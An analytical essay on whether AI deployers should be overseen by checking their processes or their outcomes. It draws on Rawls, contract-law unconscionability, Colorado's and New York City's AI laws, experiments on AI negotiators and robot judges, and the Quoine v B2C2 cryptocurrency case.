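**Pure procedural justice** exists when there is no separate standard for a fair outcome. If gamblers freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each holds at the end is fair. Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may take a gambler's money just because he could have lost it in a fair game.

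The third premise is true of pure procedural justice but false of imperfect procedural justice, so whether it holds for a loan or a job offer depends on which kind applies.

| Decision | Standard apart from the procedure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve a loan | Whether the applicant would repay | Imperfect |
| What interest to charge | The lender's costs and the borrower's other offers, which leave a range | Pure within the range, imperfect outside it |
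| Whom to hire | How well each candidate would do the job | Imperfect |
| Which of two equally good candidates to hire | None | Pure |

When a careful lender refuses a creditworthy applicant, the applicant is like an innocent defendant convicted in a fair trial. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, but the lender still made a mistake.

Interest rates are a more mixed case. Suppose a lender breaks even at 16.7% and the borrower's best other offer is 22%. Any rate between those two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and there is no reason outside the bargaining to prefer 18% to 20%. Honest bargaining can settle the rate within that range, but it can't justify 90%, which this borrower would accept only if she did not know about the other offer. If a borrower has no other offer, however, the range has no obvious upper limit and can include a ruinous rate.

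When equally accurate models disagree about whether an applicant would repay a loan, one of them is wrong about her. The choice between them is therefore not a tie in her case, though their equal accuracy can make a lottery look like a fair way to decide.

Rawls applied pure procedural justice to the distribution of income, but only in a society whose basic institutions were already just and gave people fair equality of opportunity. A lender can't create those conditions by improving its application form, so it can't rely on his argument. For most decisions deployers make, a fair process is at best evidence of a fair outcome, and the strength of that evidence depends on the facts.

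### Making the company justify its terms

Contract lawyers have had a similar dispute. Nancy Kim, a law professor, wrote a book in 2013 about "wrap contracts", which people accept without a signature, usually by clicking. She thought courts had become far too willing to treat a click as consent.

One of her examples is a 2014 case about 23andMe, which sold DNA testing kits for $99. Customers saw the terms only when they registered a kit they had already bought. A customer who rejected them would lose about $35 in charges and shipping, and could get no refund after thirty days. The court found the arbitration clause procedurally unfair but enforced it because its terms seemed ordinary and the test required substantive unfairness as well.

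Kim proposed that courts stop testing procedural and substantive unconscionability separately. Courts would instead presume that a wrap term is unconscionable, and the company could rebut the presumption by showing either that a statute expressly allows the term or that the customer could have had a different one.

Waisman (2015), in *Preserving Substantive Unconscionability*, agreed with her diagnosis but thought that this would remove the substantive half of the doctrine, which might make it easier for firms to protect one-sided terms from judges. He argued that if judicial review of terms has become too porous, courts should close the gaps. Suppose a lender charges 90% and makes borrowers give up the right to sue. It could add an option to take the same loan at 140% and keep the right to sue. Nobody would choose it, but the lender could say that borrowers had an alternative.

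Kim replied the same year, in *The Wrap Contract Morass* (2015), that Waisman had misread her. Her plan relies mostly on process, but even if a company rebuts the presumption, the court can still find the term or the alternative unconscionable. An email provider could let users pay to keep their data private, for example, as long as the fee was not "shockingly excessive".

Kim conceded that judges who dislike assessing terms might let excessive alternatives through, so she added a rule that the standard contract must preserve the customer's rights. The company may then offer a discount to anyone who gives up a right. She expects less exaggeration this way, since a company has no reason to inflate a discount it has to give. But the company also sets the price before the discount. The lender could charge 95% with the right to sue and 90% without it. The discount would look reasonable even though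 both rates are ruinous, and an auditor would notice this only by comparing them with rates elsewhere.

Other contributors to the same symposium worried that better disclosure would make it harder for consumers to escape unfair bargains. Kim accepted that a visible term weakens a claim of unfair surprise, but she called the danger "more theoretical than realistic" because few such claims succeed. An overseer who certifies a deployer's notices would run the same risk, since the deployer could show a judge the certificate as proof that the customer knew what she was agreeing to.

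Kim's most interesting ideas use procedural rules to change the terms themselves. Companies would have to test whether users notice a term, with the tools they already use to track attention to advertisements. They would also need a separate click for each right a customer gives up. She expects these clicks to annoy customers, which would lead companies to ask for fewer rights, but she doesn't expect customers to read more.

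### Worse deals that nobody noticed

A more practical defence of process audits is that people who know what is happening and can complain will object to bad results themselves, so the overseer can wait for complaints. An experiment by the AI company Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, spent a few minutes asking each person what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without checking back with them. In the one version of the market whose trades people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

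Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know this, and they rated the results of all four markets before learning which one was real.

The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one pair of markets, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

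People represented by Opus agents did not feel better treated, however. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

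The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, mostly for small sums, and had little reason to look for unfairness. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate the Opus agents' advantage if those agents also found better opportunities, because the prices come from completed deals, which were not a random sample.

The two ends of the fairness scale stand for opposite complaints, so if one person thinks a deal cheated the seller and another thinks it cheated the buyer, their ratings average out to "fair". On the separate satisfaction question, which avoids this problem, Opus users scored 0.22 points higher. That gap was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of about 0.7 points. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people can't tell a worse deal from a better one, but better evidence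 that an overseer who relied on complaints would have heard few.

A defender of process audits could reasonably object that this process was unfair because Anthropic hid which model each person had, and an auditor should ask for that disclosure. But learning that Haiku is bargaining for her helps a seller only if she knows that Haiku gets worse prices, and Anthropic found that out by comparing prices. It is not clear that giving people more control over their agents would have helped either. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no significant difference to what they paid or received once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

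### Repairing the reasoning alone

Engineers can test more directly whether a fair process leads to fair outcomes by repairing a model's decision process and measuring how its decisions change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this on seven datasets in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. Like Popoola and Sheppard, they penalized the model during training when its decision process differed between matched people.

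The score for the decision process runs from 0 to 1, where a high score means that a statistical test on 100 matched pairs found little difference in reasoning. The repair raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.92 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The outcome measure was the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, such as "will repay" or "will reoffend".

| Data | Outcome gap, ordinary model | Outcome gap, repaired process |
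|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 18.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Bank marketing | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Credit-card default | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Income (KDD census) | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Bar exam results (LSAT) | 20.1 | 6.3 |
| Artificial data | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Average | 19.1 | 12.2 |

Fairer reasoning usually narrowed the gap, by about a third on average. This supports the weaker claim that a good process is evidence of a good outcome. The results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had resampled the bank, default and KDD data to make them less fair, and the repair did well on all three.

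The gap grew on COMPAS, where the ordinary model's reasoning was already fairly even. The repair had little bias to remove, and the remaining gap came mostly from the data. This is clearer with the artificial data, where the repaired model got a perfect score for its process but a gap of 22 points remained because the researchers had built a difference between the groups into the data. Someone who believes that a fair procedure makes its results fair has to call that gap fair. Perhaps it is if it reflects a real difference in ability to repay, but it isn't if police arrested one group more often for the same conduct. An auditor can't find out which by looking inside the model.

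The researchers also tried the opposite repair, using three established methods to shrink the outcome gap without correcting the reasoning. The gaps fell, but the process scores stayed near zero. On COMPAS and the bar exam data, where the reasoning had been relatively fair, it became unfair. The models had learned to favour the disadvantaged group to offset the bias in the data. Outcomes were fair without such a correction only when both the data and the reasoning were fair, and the gaps were then between 0.2 and 5.3 points.

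### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law in the United States on AI that makes important decisions about people. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. The law aimed to prevent an outcome, but it relied on process to do so, by requiring risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

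Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*).

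The new law is Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and it applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A deployer has four main duties:

- **Notice.** It must tell people that it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice or a link near the transaction is enough.
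- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision in plain language, along with the part the technology played.
- **Correction.** It must tell people who ask how to correct wrong personal data, but they have no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".
- **Human review.** It must offer reconsideration by a trained person with the power to overrule the system, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

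The lender's refused applicant can therefore correct a wrong income figure. But if the figure is right and the model overstates her risk of default, she can't demand a correction and can only turn to the human reviewer.

One part of the law still depends on comparing outcomes. A higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than the terms given to "similarly situated consumers" and is likely to limit the person's access. A lender therefore has to compare its customers' prices to know whom to notify.

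The legislature also did not decide that a fair process excuses an unfair result. Complying with the act is no defence under any other law, and people can still sue developers and deployers under the state's discrimination statutes. But the duty to look for discrimination before somebody sues no longer exists. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the work would need two fifths of one full-time post.

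xAI's lawsuit may still matter. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that it could delay the new act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was on hold, though xAI had brought it against the repealed law. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1 and does not appear to have issued final ones by early December.

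### Who uses the notice

People probably won't read Colorado's first notice. Online shoppers almost never open licence agreements. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause.

An explanation after a refusal is more promising, because the person now has a reason to read it, but they may still not act on it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people insured through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of their denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that people did appeal. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so that rate doesn't necessarily apply to all denials. But at least some people who would have won never appealed, and a process auditor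 who checked that every letter mentioned the right to appeal would not have detected this.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The protection in Colorado's law depends mostly on human review, and the evidence on how well that works is discouraging. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 paper by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, reports an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants. Without AI help, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time.

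Reviewers who overrule a system may not improve on it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The remaining tenth beat it on both accuracy and fairness, so some reviewers are worth having, but an overseer would need their results to identify them.

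Neither study matches Colorado's review exactly. The people screening applicants had not heard from anyone who objected, whereas a Colorado reviewer will have a complaint and must consider the primary evidence. She may do better for that reason, but she also works for the company that made the decision.

### The fight over the rules

The attorney general's draft rules mainly concern when a human decision-maker is independent enough that the act does not apply to the tool. The August draft offered two standards. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, said the second would make it easier for deployers to fall outside the act, and the attorney general chose it for the October draft.

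Under that draft, officials would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial information.

Business groups still objected. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool would trigger it, which gives companies less reason to employ her. The Chamber also wanted twelve months to comply and a looser rule on human review. It described the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to overrule. This omits the statute's duties to consider primary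 evidence and not to default to the system's output. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws at the October 26 hearing.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day, go further and generally require businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

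The Chamber is right that agreeing with a tool does not prove that someone deferred to it, but this also makes deference easy to hide. If a loan officer agrees with the model in 98 of 100 cases, the model may be very good or she may be approving whatever appears on her screen, and her training records and written authority will look the same either way. To tell the difference, an auditor has to find cases that the model got wrong and count how many the officer corrected.

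## Are fair outcomes enough?

Counting how many of a model's mistakes a loan officer corrects is a check on results. An overseer might conclude that she needs only checks of this kind. She would require the lender's approvals and interest rates to be fair, audit them once a year, and leave the notices, the training and the model to the lender.

Three claims support this plan. Results are what help or harm people, since an applicant needs the loan more than a well-written letter. An auditor can measure results from the lender's records without inspecting the model. And a lender that must meet a standard for results will find the best process itself, because it knows its business better than a regulator does. The plan is also harder to cheat than a process audit, since a deployer can doctor a model's explanations more easily than it can hide how many people it refused.

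### A right decision without reasons

Suppose the lender's model never makes a mistake. It refuses a woman who would have defaulted, and the lender gives her no reason. If results are all that matter, nobody has wronged her, because the loan would have left her worse off.

She could still complain that she has nothing to act on. If she knew the lender had turned her down because of her card debts, she could pay them off and apply again. A defender of outcome audits can accommodate this complaint by counting later loans among the results. She could also complain that the lender decided something important about her without letting her speak, and that is harder to accommodate. A court that jailed a guilty man without a trial would wrong him even though it reached the right result.

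*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) draws on two legal philosophers whose accounts imply that a hearing has value even if it doesn't change the outcome. Lon Fuller thought that court cases are distinctive because the person affected takes part, by offering evidence and arguments for a decision in her favour. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedure shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

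Both were writing about law, and a lender is not a court. A shop may refuse a sale without listening to the customer's arguments. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's benefits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused borrower to the lender's specific reasons but not to a hearing.

Courts have disagreed about whether a secret formula denies people a fair chance to reply. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consult COMPAS at sentencing, although the defendant could not find out how it weighed his answers. The next year a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim against their school district for rating them with a vendor's secret formula. The teachers mainly objected that they could not check their scores for errors, so even their complaint was partly about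 results.

The argument from respect doesn't determine how much speed or accuracy to give up for a hearing. If hearings delayed every loan by a month, most applicants would probably prefer a quick answer. But giving reasons adds little burden, so an overseer can fairly require them for any decision that matters much to someone, and reserve hearings for decisions that could ruin a person.

### Robot judges

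Chen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary Americans think a machine can judge someone fairly. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people who matched the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which a decision goes against a man called John Smith. In one story, an arbitrator denies him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudged lens. In the others, a judge denies him bail on a marijuana charge or sentences him for manslaughter.

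The researchers randomly varied three details: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John could present his case in person, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. John addressed the algorithm by speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Where people could follow the reasoning, a flowchart showed how much each factor mattered. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

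People rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each added about 0.3 points. The gap in ratings did not differ significantly between the stories, even though deciding a manslaughter sentence requires moral judgement and assessing a smudge on a lens does not. People thought the arbitration over the camera was the least fair of the three, regardless of who decided it.

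In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The average ratings were:

| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning nobody can follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning people can follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Overall, the algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human, about a third of a standard deviation. Offering both a hearing and clear reasoning raised scores by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a human who offered neither and an algorithm that offered both. A human who offers both still scores higher, so the finding supports using an AI judge only when the human process it replaces is poor.

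Participants also said how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether he would have felt able to put his case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in fairness ratings between human and algorithm, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and having a voice for 2%. These shares are valid only if nothing else shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the experiment cannot check. If they are roughly right, much of the distrust of robot judges is a worry about wrong answers, which supports the case for judging by results. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge even in stories where John lost, so people were not judging by the result alone.

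The participants read about John and had nothing at stake. They also answered before chatbots made talking to a computer ordinary, and attitudes may have changed since. Chen and colleagues warn that a deployer could exploit their findings by offering long hearings that never affect the outcome. An auditor therefore can't treat customer satisfaction as proof that a hearing is genuine, and would have to check how often hearings change decisions.

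The design of an appeal matters too. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. They also cite a study in which social media users complained that they got no reply to their appeals against moderation decisions.

### What the records leave out

An auditor can calculate approval rates from the lender's files but not error rates, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

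The lender approved 90 of its 200 applicants from group B. Suppose that 81 of the 90 repay. If none of the 110 people it refused would have repaid, the false positive rate is zero. If all 110 would have repaid, the rate is 110 / (110 + 81), or 58%. The lender's records are consistent with any rate from zero to 58%.

Lending to a random 20 of the 110 would narrow the range. If 8 of them repay, the best guess is that 44 of the 110 would have, which makes the false positive rate 35%. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 45%. The lender would also have made 12 bad loans. An employer has even less evidence, since few firms would hire rejected applicants at random.

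Even selection rates are unreliable for small groups, because chance alone can produce a large gap among 20 people. Suppose an employer's software advances half of all applicants but only 40% of a group that makes up 2% of them. The employer would need about 5,000 applicants, 100 of them from the group, for the gap to reach two standard errors. Pooling several employers' records gives a larger sample but can hide what any one employer did, as it might in the case against Workday.

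Averages also hide mistakes about individuals. If the software confuses a woman's file with that of someone with the same name and a criminal record, it may reject her, and one such error in ten thousand applications won't noticeably change any group's rate. The rates don't show when a model reached the same decision about two people by different reasoning, either.

A tool can even pass an impact ratio test while being wrong about nearly everyone. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions only in German and got 6 out of 9 for English. An app that gave meaningless scores could still have a perfect impact ratio if it gave them equally to women and men.

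### What deployers do when someone is counting

Environmental regulation offers a good precedent for setting a standard and leaving the method to the company. Regulators often limit a factory's chimney emissions and let the owner choose the equipment. This works as long as the owner can't improve the reading without reducing the pollution. Volkswagen got better readings without cutting pollution on the road by programming its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended.

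An employer that had to keep its impact ratio above 0.8 might work out which of its requirements matter for the job and drop the others, as the overseer hopes. It could also choose candidates at random, which would give every group about the same selection rate but ignore ability. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) discuss the concern that auditors will pick whichever data or model produces the best figures. When Wang and colleagues used standard methods to shrink outcome gaps, two models that had reasoned roughly evenly no longer did.

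The most direct evidence on outcome audits of AI comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place to require them for commercial hiring software.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

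The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. She compares the share of each group that the tool moves forward or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied.

An audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. The employer then interviews the 200 highest scorers, 150 men and 50 women. The chance of an interview is 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33 that the audit does not report. Auditing one tool at a time causes a similar problem. If two tools in a row each have a ratio of 0.85 for women, both look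 acceptable, but the process as a whole has a ratio of 0.72.

Many tools fall outside the law because it applies only to those that replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If a recruiter officially gives a score the same weight as the CV, the law doesn't cover the tool, however much the score influences her. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them.

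The required audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. It may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so audits frequently reported no results for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These counts don't show how many employers broke New York City's law on automated hiring tools, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer ignored the law or decided its software wasn't covered.

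Some employers responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It is impossible to say whether their applicants benefited, since the law does not require anyone to audit human recruiters.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

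When an employer has too few historical records, the law allows the auditor to use test data instead, and about one in six of the audit reports did. In at least one of these, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Even audits based on real records could pool many employers' data, so a company could publish an audit containing few or none of its own decisions.

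Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems, because an audit that reports a dozen or more combinations of race and sex will often contain a low ratio by chance, especially if some of the groups are small.

Missing data could also make the tools look better than they were. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

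s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose 135 of 300 women advance, or 45%, against 50% of men, so the published ratio is 0.9. Suppose also that another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 135 / 400, or 34%, and the ratio would be 0.68. The ratio could be as high as 1.18 if they were all women and the tool selected them.

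On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. Dividing them between the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants lowered the figure to 28%.

Employers can't always fill such gaps. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* reports that the tools' vendors sometimes lack access to data on race or sex. The law puts its duties on employers and doesn't require vendors to cooperate.

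### Who checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Auditing the Audits*, published in 2025, reported no known enforcement action by the department.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, and many never reached it. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. DLA Piper adds that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted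 most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

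### Whether the law or the idea failed

A defender of outcome audits can reply that New York never tried her plan, because the city required employers to measure outcomes but not to meet a standard. It also let employers decide whether the law covered them, and it hardly checked. The low number of published audits is therefore evidence about self-declared coverage and weak enforcement, but it is weak evidence of how employers would behave if they had to meet a standard.

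Better drafting could fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. They also recommend that employers keep old reports available, use a standard machine-readable format, and examine more groups. A legislature could also require sellers to hand over data, count the people an employer interviewed instead of those who scored above the median, and cover any tool whose output a recruiter sees.

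New York may also soon have a stronger rule for consumer prices. The department must now complete a lengthy rulemaking before it can challenge a business practice as unconscionable, but a bill before the City Council since November 12, 2026, would let it act faster. According to WilmerHale, the bill covers practices that unfairly exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge or ability, or that produce a "gross disparity" between the price and the value received. Because either is enough, the department could challenge a price without proving anything wrong with the sale. It would still need a standard of comparison to decide what the goods were worth.

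A binding standard would give employers more reason to improve their hiring, but also more reason to choose data that makes their tools look fair or to argue that the law doesn't cover those tools. Rewriting the standard would not show whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, or make the selection rate for a group of 20 people reliable.

Measuring outcomes also doesn't show what caused them. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer that uses AI to set premiums. After customers complain, an auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. She can trace the cause only because she also has access to the insurer's systems. The model had learned from old records, from a time when those areas had unusually many young drivers and therefore more accidents. Without that access, she could have reported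 the gap, but the insurer could have cited the same old records as proof that those neighbourhoods were riskier.

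## Does the contract-law test fit AI?

An overseer who can't rely on process or outcomes alone needs a way to weigh them together. American judges do this in contract cases with a sliding scale, which they developed for disputes over furniture, loans and employment contracts. Cheong and Zou (2025) argue in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* that the scale also suits contracts made by software. They start with a dispute in Singapore in which a program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price, and the usual legal remedy for mistakes did not help the buyers.

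### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

Quoine ran an online exchange for trading cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its offers, so the program stopped. The supply of offers shrank over the next six days.

Some customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. When the platform calculated that two of them might be unable to repay, it automatically bought ether for them at the best price. By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its software. The software normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but Boonen had given it a fallback price so that it could keep running if there were too few. The fallback price was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market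 rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges rejected that defence. A mistake normally voids a contract only if it concerns the contract's terms, and these buyers had wrongly assumed the platform would work. The seller must also have known of the mistake or, under a more lenient rule, ought to have known of it and acted unconscionably. A program has no knowledge in this sense, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew between writing the code and the trades. Boonen would have had to foresee a chain of failures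 at another company. The majority accepted that his fallback price was opportunistic but not sinister.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that a computer had failed. In his view, B2C2 could not in good conscience keep the money after finding out.

### When nobody chose the price

The majority could investigate what Boonen was thinking because he had picked the number 10. The judges limited their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what a programmer told them to. Cheong and Zou argue that this approach doesn't work for machine learning, because developers often can't predict what a trained system will do.

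The approach fails whenever nobody chose the output, even if the system's answers don't vary. A neural network that scores loan applicants is deterministic in the sense that it usually gives the same person the same score, but no programmer chose that score.

The judge-made versions of unconscionability in Australia, England and Singapore have a similar weakness. Courts there generally require the stronger party to have exploited a disadvantage it knew about or that was evident to it. But a company that sells through software may know nothing about a particular customer. Cheong and Zou propose that judges consider what a reasonable company ought to have known about its customers as a group. They imagine a travel insurer whose system prices policies using weather reports and social media, can quote different prices on identical facts, and keeps no record of its reasons. The insurer can't tell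 which customers it will overcharge, but it ought to know that some will pay arbitrary prices they have no means of challenging.

Cheong and Zou think two statutes deal with this better. One is section 2-302, the American provision on unconscionable contracts, applied with the sliding scale. Under it, a judge looks at the signing and the terms and does not have to establish what the seller knew. Cheong and Zou suggest that terms generated by an opaque system could count as unfair surprise, and that a very harsh result could make up for weak evidence about the process.

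Quoine's customers would have had a better argument under the sliding scale than under the doctrine of mistake. The price was more extreme than in any of the American cases, and the customers had no chance to see it, because the platform traded without contacting them. But B2C2 had hidden nothing from them, and one of the two customers was a trading company that had chosen to use an automated exchange. An American judge might well have agreed with the Singapore majority that people who trade this way accept whatever the programs do.

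Treating opacity as surprise also doesn't help an auditor tell a good deployment from a bad one. Few customers understand the software that sets their prices, so almost every deployment would start with some procedural unfairness, as standard forms do in California. The auditor would have to look for something worse, such as a deployer that could have explained its prices and chose not to.

### A college and its two safeguards

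The other statute is Australia's consumer law, which forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia applied this ban to an organisation's way of working.

Captain Cook College sold online diplomas for between A$13,000 and A$20,000. The federal government paid the fees, and students who stayed enrolled past a deadline owed the government that amount plus 20%. The college found most of its students through agents, who earned a commission on each student still enrolled after the deadline. Some agents misled people about the debt, and others signed up people who lacked the reading skills or the computer they needed for the course.

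The college had two safeguards against this. A staff member phoned each applicant, usually 48 hours after she applied and without the agent there, to check that she understood the commitment. The college also withdrew students who had not taken part if it could not reach them before the deadline. Agents complained that enrolling was too difficult, and some took their recruits elsewhere. On September 7, 2015, the college began letting agents make the call with the student beside them and stopped withdrawing these students.

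| | Ten months before the change | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Still enrolled after the first deadline | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those who never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

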